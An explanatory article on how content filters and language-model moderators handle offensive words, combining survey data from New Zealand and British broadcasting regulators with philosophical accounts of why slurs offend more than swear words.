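# Which Words Should AI Systems Block? Slurs, Swearing and Cultural Differences in Offense

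## What counts as an offensive word, and what can a filter do about it?

An offensive word is one that a community treats as rude, insulting or taboo. How offensive most such words are depends on who is speaking, to whom and where. The word *queer*, for example, appears in the titles of university courses and film festivals, and many people use it to describe themselves, but it is a serious insult when shouted at strangers in the street. Social networks, games, email systems and chatbots use software called content filters to screen text for offensive words, since no company could hire enough people to read everything first. For every filter, somebody has to decide which words to look for and what happens when one turns up.

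### Swear words, slurs and what people do with them

An expletive, or swear word, is a taboo word, usually sexual, bodily or religious in origin, that expresses strong feeling. It need not target anyone: a person who drops a hammer on a toe and says "fuck" has insulted nobody. A slur disparages people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, religion, sexuality or disability. The n-word is the best-known English example. Blasphemy is speech that treats something sacred with contempt or carelessness, and its force depends heavily on the listener's faith. "Christ!", from someone who has just missed a bus, passes unnoticed in many offices and upsets some devout Christians. (The categories overlap. "Goddamn" is an expletive to most English speakers and a blasphemy to some.)

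How a speaker uses a word matters as much as which word it is. In reclaimed use, members of the group that a slur targets use it to express solidarity or pride, as when a lesbian comedian greets her audience as "my fellow queers". Mention is quoting or discussing a word without insulting anyone with it. Examples include a teacher explaining the history of the n-word and a victim telling the police what an attacker shouted.

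Nozza and Hovy (2022) observe in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* that context should show whether a writer is using a word or talking about it. They add that text on the open internet also ends up in places nobody planned for, such as the data developers use to train language models. A quotation can then appear without the context that showed the writer was talking about the word.

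The same two researchers, who study how computers process human language, use the phrase "hierarchy of offense" in the ethics note at the end of their paper. It means the ranking of offensive words by how severely people judge them. Their example is that people often accept "fuck" in company where they would not accept the n-word. They also write that obscenity depends on culture and on social and religious background, so a word that disturbs one reader does not bother another. These claims are slightly in tension, because if background decides how bad a word is, no single ranking can hold for everyone. They assert the ranking in passing, and surveys of the public are better evidence for it.

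It isn't always clear which words count as offensive. Nozza and Hovy surveyed how 150 research papers mask words and found that some put asterisks in *queer* and *dumb*, which are not vulgar in themselves.

### Three kinds of filter

Suppose someone posts this on a forum: "Some boys shouted 'queer' at my brother, so we fucking left." The writer is only quoting the slur, and the expletive isn't aimed at anyone.

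The simplest filter is a word list, or blocklist. The software converts a post to lower case, splits it into words and compares each one with the list, and any match triggers an action. If a post contains "queer" and "fucking", a list with both words matches it twice. A list with "queer" and "fuck" matches it only once, because "fucking" is a different word, so the designer must either add every ending by hand or search for the letters f-u-c-k anywhere in the text. The method is fast and takes little computing power, and anyone who can see the list can see why it caught a post. But it is easy to evade with altered spellings, and Nozza and Hovy give "$h!t", "sh1t" and "s.h.i.t." as examples that people invent to get past such lists.

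A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to be offensive or hateful, usually from 0 to 1. People called annotators label thousands of example texts, say as toxic or not toxic, and training then adjusts the model until its outputs fit those labels as closely as possible. The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts on any text that scores above it. If the sentence about the brother scored 0.78 (an invented figure), a forum with a threshold of 0.7 would act on it, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would leave it up.

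A classifier's scores do not rank words by how offensive they are, although they are easy to misread that way. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the best-known classifier of this kind. They point out that its score measures neither how severe a text is nor how many annotators would agree about it, and they describe the 0.7 threshold that researchers often apply as ad hoc. So if a swear word scores 0.9 and a slur scores 0.8, the swear word is not necessarily worse.

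The newest kind of filter is a language model that reads a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a freely downloadable model of this kind, contrasts it with a traditional classifier. A traditional classifier learns the rules only indirectly, from examples that people labeled under them. The newer model takes both the policy and the text as input and returns a decision along with its reasoning.

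For the forum, the policy might be: "Remove posts that use a slur to attack someone. Allow posts that quote a slur to report abuse. Allow swearing that targets nobody." A model that applied this correctly would allow the sentence about the brother. On a site for young children, the policy might be "No swearing", and the same model should then report the sentence as a violation, without retraining. Documentation from UC San Diego shows a sample policy that has the model return only a 1 or a 0 and the name of a category, which the surrounding program turns into "blocked" or "allowed".

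OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, and that the model is slow and costly to run on everything a platform carries. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out text that might matter and sends only that text to a reasoning model. Many real systems probably combine models this way, in which case a post that the first stage wrongly passes over may never reach the better model.

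### Scunthorpe and other mistakes

A false positive is text that a filter acts on even though it breaks no sensible rule, which results in over-blocking. A false negative is text that breaks a rule but gets through. For example, a word list would miss "People like your brother shouldn't be allowed near children" because no list would include any of its words. Hartmann and colleagues report that the classifier they studied also systematically missed implicit hatred like this.

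Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false positives but lets more abuse through. At any given error rates, the rarer abuse is, the larger the share of caught posts that are innocent. In a hypothetical forum with 10,000 posts, 100 of them abusive, a filter that catches 90% of the abusive posts and wrongly catches 5% of the others would catch 90 abusive posts and 495 innocent ones, so about 85% of the posts it caught would be innocent.

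The simplest form of over-blocking is the Scunthorpe problem, in which a harmless word contains a banned string of letters. In April 1996 the profanity filter of AOL, then a large internet provider, stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of its name spell a vulgar word for the female genitals. Residents of Penistone and Clitheroe have had similar trouble. The problem also occurs in German, where *Staatsexamen* (state examination) contains "sex". Filters that replace words instead of blocking them have turned "classic" into "clbuttic".

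Matching only whole words fixes most of these cases, and a list of exceptions fixes more. In 2008 the free wireless service in the New Zealand town of Whakatāne blocked searches for the town's own name, because the filter matched words by sound and "wh" in Māori usually sounds like "f". The town added its name to the exceptions. Neither fix helps much when a word has both an innocent and an offensive meaning. In 2006 a filter blocked a Manchester man's emails objecting to a planning application because they contained the word "erection". In 2011 security software flagged a Dudley councillor's email that mentioned a local meatball dish, which shares its name with the anti-gay f-slur. Exempting that word would also have let the slur through.

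The problem is thirty years old and still leads people to rename things. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium renamed Shub-Niggurath, a monstrous deity from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, as Shub-Gorath in a forthcoming board game. Girdwood (2026) reports in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins* that the publisher said the old name sometimes triggers automatic filters, although Lovecraft scholars agree that it does not derive from the n-word. Chaosium's other reason was that some people had told it the name could hurt players, particularly given Lovecraft's own views. The filters matched the name by accident, but some readers disliked it too, so this is not quite a clean false positive. Girdwood adds that filters can suppress a marketing post or block an advertisement silently, which leaves a publisher guessing and gives it a reason to change the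 name in advance.

### Where a filter acts, and how

A designer can act on a word at four points: in the data that trains a language model, in a user's post to other people, in a user's request to a chatbot, and in the chatbot's reply. The same word may call for different treatment at each. Someone who asks a chatbot what a slur means has to type the slur, and blocking the request would stop a person who is trying to avoid giving offense. Filtering the training data is the least visible step. It happens before the model exists, as Hartmann and colleagues note, so the model cannot learn from text that the filter wrongly removes, and users cannot appeal the decision.

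The possible responses are fewer than the debates about them suggest:

- Leave the text as it is.
- Mask the word by replacing some or all of its letters with symbols ("f*ck"), so that people can still read the rest.
- Flag the text for review, so that a person decides.
- Remove the text.
- Refuse, which applies to chatbots: the system declines to do what the user asked.

A mistake does more harm under some of these responses than under others. Masking "queer" in the post about the brother is a nuisance, but removing the post deletes a report of abuse. Flagging takes a moderator's time, even though it seems like a safe middle course. On the invented forum above, a moderator would read 585 posts to find 90 bad ones.

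### Perspective, and what is replacing it

For most of the past decade the standard classifier was Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. A website or other program sent it a short text over the internet and got back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. The service was free, covered 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. AI developers used it to remove text from training data and to grade what their finished models wrote.

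This definition of toxicity does not distinguish expletives from slurs. Perspective offered separate scores for profanity and "identity attack", which come close to that distinction, but Hartmann and colleagues found that later work mostly kept only the general toxicity score. The tool also scored each text in isolation, with no information about who wrote it or to whom. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published that failure and ran a public competition to fix it, which few commercial providers would have done. Perspective has a bad reputation partly because it was easier to inspect than its rivals.

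Its scores also changed without notice. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored a widely used collection of test prompts with a later version of the tool. Jigsaw had retrained the model, and the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. It offers users no direct help in moving to another.

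Many platforms are moving to language models. Some customers of the forum software Discourse already use one to sort their posts, according to the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*. Reddit is making the change on a larger scale. Its existing tool, Automod, looks for particular words, phrases or patterns, while its new Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that moderators can test a rule on old posts first and choose whether a suspected breach goes to a queue for a person to read or is removed automatically. Reddit has tried the system in more than 700 communities and says it is not yet ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated ones.

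In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that more advanced AI would take over much of the work of its outside reviewers (Meta, 2026). It said the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to regional slang and code words. The results it published then covered scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but not slurs. By June, the company aimed to hand over more than 90% of review for some formats to AI by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

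Meta employees have since told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports the company's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both could be true, because Meta's figures are averages, and an average can improve while the handling of insults in a less common language gets worse. Separate error rates for slurs in each language would show whether this has happened, but the company's statement does not include them.

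Hartmann and colleagues also worry that policy-reading models leave the definition of offense to whoever writes the policy. A forum owner who writes "remove severe slurs, allow mild swearing" has not said which words are severe, so the model will use whatever ranking it learned in training.

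## Which words do people judge worst, and who disagrees?

Broadcasting regulators rule on complaints about what people say on television and radio, so they need to know which words the public minds most. Regulators in New Zealand and the United Kingdom published new surveys in 2026. In both countries, people generally judge slurs more harshly than swear words and rank racial slurs among the worst. But there are many exceptions, and in New Zealand, where the figures are detailed enough to check, the ranking changes from one group to another, sometimes drastically.

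### New Zealand's ranking

*Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025), from New Zealand's broadcasting regulator, the Broadcasting Standards Authority, gives figures for 31 words. The research company Verian surveyed 1,501 adults online for the Authority in September 2025, and the Authority released the results in February 2026. Respondents read a list of 12 settings, such as a breakfast radio show or stand-up comedy after 8.30pm. For each word they knew, they then said whether it was totally unacceptable in all 12 settings, totally acceptable in all of them, or whether that depended on the setting.

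The table shows the answers for 14 of the words as percentages. The c-word is "cunt", and the r-word is a slur for people with intellectual disabilities.

| Word | Unacceptable in all settings | Depends | Acceptable in all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 70 | 26 | 4 |
| The n-word, variant ending in -a | 67 | 29 | 5 |
| The c-word | 66 | 28 | 6 |
| A slur for South Asians | 60 | 35 | 4 |
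| The anti-gay f-slur | 59 | 36 | 6 |
| Jesus Fucking Christ | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| The r-word | 51 | 42 | 7 |
| Motherfucker | 51 | 40 | 9 |
| Slut | 46 | 46 | 8 |
| Cripple | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Fuck | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| Bitch | 32 | 51 | 17 |
| Arsehole | 31 | 50 | 19 |
| Mental | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The n-word is rated worst, at 70%, up from 65% in 2021. That is nearly twice the figure for "fuck" and more than twice that for "arsehole". Six of the ten worst-rated words concern race or ethnicity. The other four are the c-word, the anti-gay f-slur, "cocksucker" (59%) and "Jesus Fucking Christ".

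It would be a mistake to conclude that every slur outranks every swear word. "Motherfucker" ties with the r-word and is well ahead of "cripple". The c-word beats every slur on the list except the two forms of the n-word. (The Authority classes it as misogynistic, but it is also a word for a body part that people shout at men, so it could as easily count as an expletive.)

The Authority's figures average 53% for words about race and ethnicity, 52% for sexual orientation and gender identity, 47% for misogynistic words, 41% for general profanity and 40% for disability and mental health. These averages depend heavily on which words the Authority chose. Insults about disability score no higher than general profanity, but their average would be 47% without "mental".

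Few words are unacceptable to nearly everyone. For 19 of the 31 words, fewer than half of respondents said the word was unacceptable in every setting. Even for the n-word, 30% did not say this.

The Broadcasting Standards Authority also reports how many people find each word "totally or fairly" unacceptable in each setting, a looser measure that gives higher numbers. For "fuck", the share ranges from 44% when a stand-up comedian says it after 8.30pm to 74% when a breakfast radio host does. For the n-word, it ranges only from 78% to 89%, partly because a share that starts at 78% can't rise much further. Still, people find "fuck" from a breakfast host almost as unacceptable as the n-word from a late-night comedian, so any single ranking of slurs and swear words has to specify where the words appear.

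### What British audiences distinguish

The British research is larger. For *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), a report by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,289 adults online in March 2026. The survey covered 183 words and phrases, each judged by at least 1,000 people. Respondents rated each term once for television before 9pm and once for television after it. Broadcasters should not generally show material unsuitable for children before 9pm, which is known as the "watershed". Ofcom had never before given individual words separate ratings for the two periods. Ipsos also held 24 online focus groups and 10 long interviews between April and June.

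Participants consistently distinguished swearing from discriminatory language and found swearing more acceptable because it does not target particular groups. Discriminatory language about race, nationality and ethnicity was among the least acceptable. Participants considered most swearing more acceptable after 9pm, but some racial terms harmful at any hour.

Ofcom found that people were generally more accepting of common religious exclamations than of language directed at religious groups. The New Zealand survey doesn't allow this comparison, because its only religious phrase is "Jesus Fucking Christ", which insults no religious group. The phrase also combines blasphemy with an expletive, so a respondent who objected to it may have minded "Jesus", "fucking" or the combination.

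Participants typically found references to sexual orientation and gender identity unacceptable when they perceived them as discriminatory, so the same word could presumably be acceptable in one program and not in another. They regarded language about mental and physical health as particularly sensitive. New Zealand's 20% for "mental" seems low for such a sensitive category, but the r-word scored 31 points higher there, so a finding about the whole category is a poor guide to any one word in it. Ofcom reports that cultural factors shaped how people judged non-English terms.

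Reclaimed words are a problem for any survey that gives each word one rating. Ofcom seems right to discuss them under two headings, the words themselves and the person speaking. In its 2016 research, quoted in PinkNews' *Broadcast regulator* (2016), participants thought that gay people had reclaimed "queer" and some older slurs for gay men and lesbians as expressions of their own identity. They did not find the words offensive when used that way, but otherwise generally found them unacceptable. They put the anti-gay f-slur among the strongest language and thought speakers were much more likely to use it as an insult.

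Ofcom's rules do not exactly match the public's ranking. Its Broadcasting Code bars "the most offensive language" from television before the watershed, and Ofcom counts "fuck" as such language. It found ITV2 in breach over *Gordon Ramsay's Food Stars USA*, shown at 8.25 on a May morning in 2026. The channel had removed the swearing from the sound, but the subtitles came from the wrong version and included "fuck" and "fucking".

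In another case, a guest on the station Talk used the c-word at 11.44am in September 2025 while reading from a social media post in a discussion about political violence. According to RadioToday's *Talk in breach after radio guest drops a C-bomb before lunch*, Ofcom accepted that the quotation was relevant but still found a breach. These rules exist largely to protect children, so they can treat "fuck" as severely as an insult that adults consider far worse.

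### Who disagrees, and about what

People disagree about offensive words in two ways: they rank the words differently, or they differ in how strict they are. If two groups differ only in strictness, a filter can use the same ranking for both with a different cut-off for each, but adjusting the cut-offs won't be enough if the groups rank the words differently.

The Broadcasting Standards Authority publishes enough detail to tell these apart. The table gives the percentage of each group who found a word totally or fairly unacceptable in broadcasting. The last row is the average across all 31 words, calculated from the Authority's figures.

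| Word | Everyone | Men 40–59 | Women 60+ | No religion | Christian | NZ European | Asian | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 84 | 76 | 92 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 80 | 89 |
| The c-word | 79 | 64 | 93 | 74 | 88 | 80 | 80 | 89 |
| The anti-gay f-slur | 77 | 65 | 85 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 77 | 86 |
| The r-word | 71 | 54 | 87 | 71 | 74 | 72 | 62 | 82 |
| Jesus Fucking Christ | 67 | 50 | 81 | 53 | 84 | 63 | 73 | 83 |
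| Motherfucker | 66 | 52 | 81 | 55 | 81 | 62 | 78 | 78 |
| Fuck | 56 | 42 | 72 | 45 | 72 | 52 | 64 | 69 |
| Bitch | 50 | 38 | 58 | 44 | 57 | 46 | 64 | 63 |
| Mental | 31 | 19 | 43 | 23 | 41 | 28 | 34 | 50 |
| Average, all 31 words | 65 | 51 | 78 | 61 | 72 | 64 | 66 | 78 |

Pacific peoples (New Zealanders with roots in Samoa, Tonga and other Pacific islands) were the least accepting ethnic group, and were stricter than the national average on all 31 words. Their ratings put the words in roughly the same order as everyone else's, although the slur for South Asians came first (91%), just ahead of the n-word and the c-word. They differed most from the national average on some of the mildest words, such as "mental". Only 107 to 165 Pacific respondents rated each word, so any one of these figures could be off by several points.

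Asian and European New Zealanders are the opposite case. Their averages are nearly the same, at 66% and 64%, but they differ considerably in how they rank the words. Asian respondents objected much more than Europeans to "motherfucker" and "bitch", and less to the r-word. For "coconut", an insult aimed at Pacific Islanders, the figures were 49% among Asian respondents and 69% among Europeans.

Christians were stricter overall than people with no religion, but hardly any of the difference comes from racial slurs. In both groups, 85% objected to the n-word, while the gap was 31 points for "Jesus Fucking Christ" and 27 for "fuck". The blasphemy is the third most unacceptable of the 31 words among Christians but 24th among people with no religion, below almost every slur. The Authority concludes that religion plays no role in how people judge racist words. That fits these two groups well but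 people of other faiths less well, since 77% of them objected to the n-word. However, they are a small group that combines Hindus, Muslims, Buddhists and others.

Women were stricter than men at every age, and women over 60 were the strictest of all. The most tolerant were men aged 40 to 59. (The Authority's summary gives that place to "older men", but men over 60 average 57%, against 51% for the middle-aged.)

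Age also affects how people rank the words. "Jesus Fucking Christ" drew objections from 69% of men over 60 and 69% of women under 30. More of the older men objected to it than to the anti-gay f-slur (65%), while far more of the young women objected to the slur (85%). Young men and young women differ more on slurs than on swearing, with a gap of 14 points on the anti-gay f-slur and only 4 on "fuck". More young men than young women objected to "arsehole".

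The New Zealand figures offer little evidence that the people a slur targets judge it most harshly. A slur for Māori got 61% from Māori respondents, 65% from Europeans and 75% from Pacific peoples. The slur for South Asians got 76% from Asian respondents and 84% from Māori. Some of these gaps are within sampling error, and the "Asian" category combines groups that different slurs target, so the figures don't establish that targets mind less. Some Māori may use the word among themselves, or people who often hear an insult may have got used to it. A majority's rating of a slur can overstate or understate how offensive its targets find it, so it isn't a reliable guide to their views.

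Class and education may matter too, but the New Zealand results do not show whether they do. The Authority collected household incomes but did not publish results by income, and it reports nothing on education.

### How the ranking has changed

British participants told Ofcom that society has become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discriminatory language. Ofcom's earlier research found similar shifts. In 2016, viewers and listeners were less tolerant of racist language than in 2010 and generally more tolerant of swearing, according to the Royal Television Society's *Ofcom report reveals changing attitude to racist language*. In 2021, audiences were more relaxed about most swearing, particularly if it was accidental and an apology followed, according to Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed*.

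In New Zealand, by contrast, tolerance fell between 2021 and 2025. Of the 26 words in both surveys, 24 were rated "totally unacceptable" by a larger share of people in 2025, and the rise was statistically significant for 15 of them. The only significant fall was for "mental". The longer series below is more informative, and shows the percentage of people who found each word totally unacceptable in every setting.

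| Word | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 61 | 62 | 65 | 70 |
| The anti-gay f-slur | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| The r-word | 39 | 43 | 45 | 51 |
| Bitch | 20 | 25 | 29 | 32 |
| The c-word | 72 | 63 | 57 | 66 |
| Jesus Fucking Christ | 64 | 55 | 46 | 53 |
| Motherfucker | 60 | 51 | 47 | 51 |
| Fuck | 43 | 39 | 37 | 38 |

In 2013 New Zealanders considered the c-word clearly worse than the n-word, and "Jesus Fucking Christ" slightly worse than the n-word. By 2021 they considered the n-word much worse than both. This change in order matches what the British participants described. Disapproval of the slurs in the table and of "bitch" rose in every survey, while disapproval of the strong swear words and the blasphemy fell until 2021. Since then disapproval of nearly every word has risen, which mostly reflects greater strictness overall.

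The two countries' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. In New Zealand, the figure for "fuck" changed by one point between 2021 and 2025, well within the margin of error, and is still below its 2013 level. The larger rises were for slurs and the strongest insults. The c-word rose nine points, and the Broadcasting Standards Authority suggests, as a reasonable guess, that heated arguments over the word in parliament and elsewhere had drawn attention to its misogyny.

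Ofcom's finding is about how people felt society had changed, not how their own ratings had changed. Several New Zealanders had the same feeling. One Māori man in his thirties, answering a survey that found attitudes had hardened, wrote that offensive language on air had become "a lot more chill" and that this was a good thing. A middle-aged European man thought people were more desensitized and less prudish. They may have been describing what broadcasters now air or what they hear at work, and both can get coarser while the public's ratings of individual words stay the same or rise.

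New Zealanders clearly became more tolerant of offensive words only in reality television. The share who found "fuck" unacceptable there fell from 63% to 50% in four years, and the share for the anti-gay f-slur fell from 77% to 73%. The Authority attributes this to streaming, which has given people more reality shows to watch, including some built around adult relationships and conflict. If so, people's tolerance adjusts to what they expect from a type of program, and the same may well happen with types of website.

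Over a still longer period, some words stop causing much offense. In *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted*, Broadcasting Standards Authority chief executive Stacey Wood recalls that "bugger" in a truck advertisement caused national outrage around the time of the first survey in 1999. The word has long since ceased to rank among the most offensive. A word list from that year would now block a lot of speech that few New Zealanders mind.

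### What ratings of broadcast words leave out

All these figures concern broadcasting. Neither regulator asked about private messages, forums for adults or chatbot replies. Someone who objects to "fuck" from a breakfast show host may be thinking of children who could be listening, and Ofcom asked its respondents to consider the protection of children as well as their own experience. Ofcom also found that people tolerate more on video-on-demand services, where viewers have more choice and control. People might also accept more on a forum they had chosen to join, though this is an extrapolation from the video-on-demand finding.

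A rating of a word on a list also doesn't separate an attack from a quotation. In New Zealand, 85% of respondents found the n-word unacceptable from an interviewee. The question did not distinguish between an interviewee recounting racist abuse and one committing it, and people might answer very differently if it did. One respondent, a middle-aged Asian woman, wrote that such words were fine when news reporting needed them for clarity, although people mostly used them to demean others.

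People can find a word unacceptable without finding it offensive. IBTimes UK reported that older participants in Ofcom's 2016 research thought "dildo" was a rude word but felt discomfort rather than offense. People may rate a sexual word unacceptable because it embarrasses them in front of their families, whereas they more likely rate a slur unacceptable because they think it does harm. A filter designer who merges the two kinds of rating will treat embarrassment as a milder form of harm, which is questionable.

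Comparisons over time need care, particularly in Britain, where the survey method changed between 2021 and 2026. In the 2021 study, Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio*, 368 people each rated all 186 words over five days. More than ten times as many people took part in 2026, but each rated only some of the terms and gave separate answers for before and after 9pm. A change in a word's rating between the two studies could therefore be due to the method. Ofcom says only that the overall findings are broadly consistent.

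New Zealand changed its survey less from one round to the next, but it dropped the example programs that used to accompany its settings. One of its comparisons looks like a mistake. The Authority's figures imply that the share of people who object to news presenters using the n-word rose from 62% in 2018 to 84% in 2021. But the 2018 figures for news presenters match that year's "totally unacceptable in all settings" figures for every word, so the rise probably comes from comparing a strict measure with a loose one.

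The choice of words also limits the results. The 2025 survey left out five expressions from 2021, four of them Māori or Samoan, so it now provides almost no information on insults in New Zealand's other languages. It also reports ratings only from people who know a word. The ratings for "gypped", a word for being cheated that derives from "Gypsy", therefore exclude the 42% of respondents who did not know its meaning, and that group may include many who would use it without intending any insult.

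At the end of the survey, respondents could name other words they would find unacceptable on air, and 28% did. They suggested insults in Māori, Hindi and Portuguese and slurs that the Authority had not tested, but also "Karen", "ginger", "stupid", "lesbian" and "Oh my God". A filter that blocked every word somebody objected to would block "lesbian", a word that lesbians use to describe themselves.

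## Why are slurs judged worse than swear words?

Surveys show that most people find the n-word more offensive than "fuck", but not why. Philosophers and linguists have offered three main explanations: a slur has a hostile meaning, society has banned it, or a speaker reveals hostility by choosing it over a neutral word. If the ban fully explains the offense, it is right for software to block a slur wherever its letters appear, but if the meaning or the speaker's choice matters, a filter has to take account of more than the letters.

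Any explanation has to account for three awkward facts. Slurs for some groups are much more offensive than slurs for others, and one for Black people generally offends more than one for the French. A slur can also offend when it is used in a denial. Someone who says "Henrik is not a kraut", using a dated slur for Germans, denies only that Henrik is German and still insults Germans. Yet members of the target group can sometimes use the slur harmlessly among themselves.

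### How swear words offend

Swear words are the easier case. The psychologist Timothy Jay writes in *The Utility and Ubiquity of Taboo Words* that powerful institutions such as religion and the media define taboo words and punish their use, and that parents pass the prohibitions on to their children. People break these rules constantly, but ten words make up 80% of public swearing, and that set had not changed in the 20 years before Jay wrote.

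The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, separates three grounds on which a remark can deserve offense: the speaker meant to offend, the words were out of place, or the words have ugly associations. A child who tries out "fuck" at the dinner table has only said something out of place, which in Bolinger's view justifies only shallow offense. People associate slurs, like swastikas and burning crosses, with persecution, so slurs can justify much deeper offense. A remark that meets several of these grounds deserves more offense. A man who screams a slur at a stranger breaks a taboo, means to wound and invokes a history of persecution.

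Swear words still have a lot in common with slurs. If someone says "Bob said he was done with all this shit", a listener who dislikes the word will hold it against the speaker, even though the speaker is only reporting what Bob said. Adding "no offense" to "you motherfucker" does not make it much less offensive, although close friends can call each other that fondly. Bolinger concludes that whatever explains rudeness should also explain slurs. On this view, slurs and swear words differ in how bad their associations are. This does not explain how a word gets those associations.

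### A hostile meaning

One answer is that a slur's hostility is part of its meaning. Hom (2008), in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets*, argues that a slur expresses a complex property determined by the stereotypes and discriminatory practices of a racist institution. Roughly, to call Henrik a kraut is to say that he deserves the treatment anti-German bigots think Germans deserve, because he has the traits they think Germans have. Hom calls this view combinatorial externalism. The view is externalist because the meaning depends on institutions outside the speaker's mind.

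The best argument for the view is how well it explains why some slurs are more offensive than others. On this view, the n-word means something far worse than "kraut" because of its connection to slavery and segregation, which has no parallel in the history of "kraut". The view also explains why good intentions don't excuse a speaker, since individual speakers don't decide what words mean.

The strongest objection to the view that "kraut" means someone who deserves ill-treatment for being German concerns denials. Nobody deserves ill-treatment for being German, so on this view "Henrik is a kraut" is false and "Henrik is not a kraut" is true, and perhaps even a rebuke to bigots. But Germans could reasonably object to both sentences.

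A defender can reply that derogating people is different from offending them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* describes offense as a psychological state in a listener, whereas a slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates Black people even if nobody there is offended. The denial about Henrik might then offend without derogating anyone, because listeners suspect that the speaker thinks the label fits other Germans. This is plausible, but it explains the offense by what listeners infer about the speaker, which is most of what the rival accounts claim.

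Friendly use is also a problem for Hom's view, which ties a slur's meaning to racist institutions, because those institutions still exist when two friends use the word with each other. Someone who accepts the view could reply that the friends' word has acquired a second meaning. A filter would then have to determine which meaning a writer intended, and whether the sentence asserts or denies the hostile claim, before judging the text.

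### A ban

The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore took nearly the opposite view. *Contextual determinants on the meaning of the N word* quotes them as writing that "slurs are prohibited words" and that using slurs therefore offends anyone to whom the prohibitions matter. This view, called prohibitionism, easily explains why slurs offend even in denials and quotations, because a ban on a word covers every occurrence of it. Bolinger notes that Anderson and Lepore accept the surprising consequence that even the sentence "The n-word is a derogatory term" is offensive if the writer spells the word out. If they are right, blocking every slur on a word list is close to an ideal filter.

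But society prohibits swear words too, so a ban alone does not explain why people judge slurs more harshly. *Contextual determinants on the meaning of the N word* raises another objection, that pointing to a ban does not explain where the ban comes from. The best reply is probably that it matters whose ban the speaker defies. As Bolinger reads Anderson and Lepore, once a slur is taboo, people associate using it with flagrant disregard for the wishes of the community it targets. Saying "fuck" does not show this disregard, because the word does not target a community.

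The linguist Geoff Nunberg (2016) supports this reply with some history in *The Social Life of Slurs*. English had no generally accepted noun for this class of words until the 1960s. In a large archive of newspapers and magazines, the phrase "racial slur" appears 17 times before 1960, 126 times in the 1960s and 2,015 times in the 1980s. With the new term came the principle that each group should decide what others may not call it. Nineteenth-century white critics had also condemned the n-word, but they objected to it as coarse, which is roughly how people object to swearing.

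A dispute over a dictionary suggests that the ban does not fully explain why slurs offend. In 1998 Merriam-Webster's first definition of the n-word was "a black person", followed by a note that people usually find it offensive. Many people protested, including the civil rights organization NAACP. One critic, Delphine Abraham, asked for a definition that identified the word as a derogatory term. If the word's appearance alone had been the problem, the critics should have wanted it removed. Bolinger infers that the dictionary's apparent endorsement of the word offended people. A filter that used a word list would have blocked both the old definition and the proposed one.

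Lepore has since changed position. In *Inflammatory Language*, Lepore rejects both meaning and taboo as the reason slurs offend, and argues that some spoken or written forms of a slur trigger its negative associations but others do not. Antony replies in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* that a form offends because people recognize which word it is a form of.

The disagreement matters for masking. If Lepore is right, replacing letters with asterisks could remove most of the offense, because readers no longer see the form that triggers it. Some of the offense should remain, if Antony is right, when readers can still tell what the word is. For swear words, at least, the form does seem to matter. *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* argues that "fuck" affects people differently from "the f-word" partly because conditioning has tied emotion to the form, although the paper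 does not rule out that a difference in meaning explains the whole effect.

### A choice that reveals the speaker

Bolinger's own explanation is that using a slur signals hostility because the speaker could have chosen another word. Suppose everyone in a community knows that two words refer to the same group, and that people associate only one of them with a hostile attitude. A speaker who knows this and freely chooses that word signals that they share the attitude. The signal is strongest when almost nobody without the attitude uses the word and everybody knows this. Ordinary rudeness works the same way. A man who refers to his mother as "my old lady" in polite company signals disrespect because he could have said "my mother".

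This account fits the difficult cases better than its rivals. Slurs vary in force because people associate them with different attitudes, from contempt to a willingness to kill. Saying that someone is not a [slur] still offends because the speaker has chosen to use the word. The n-word signals something milder from a Black hip-hop artist than from a middle-class white man because listeners associate the two uses with different attitudes.

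Quotation usually excuses a speaker because it leaves no choice of words, for example when a listener insists on hearing exactly what somebody said. But people often criticize those who quote the n-word or the c-word in full. Bolinger can also explain this exception, because both words have a well-known short form that the speaker could have chosen instead.

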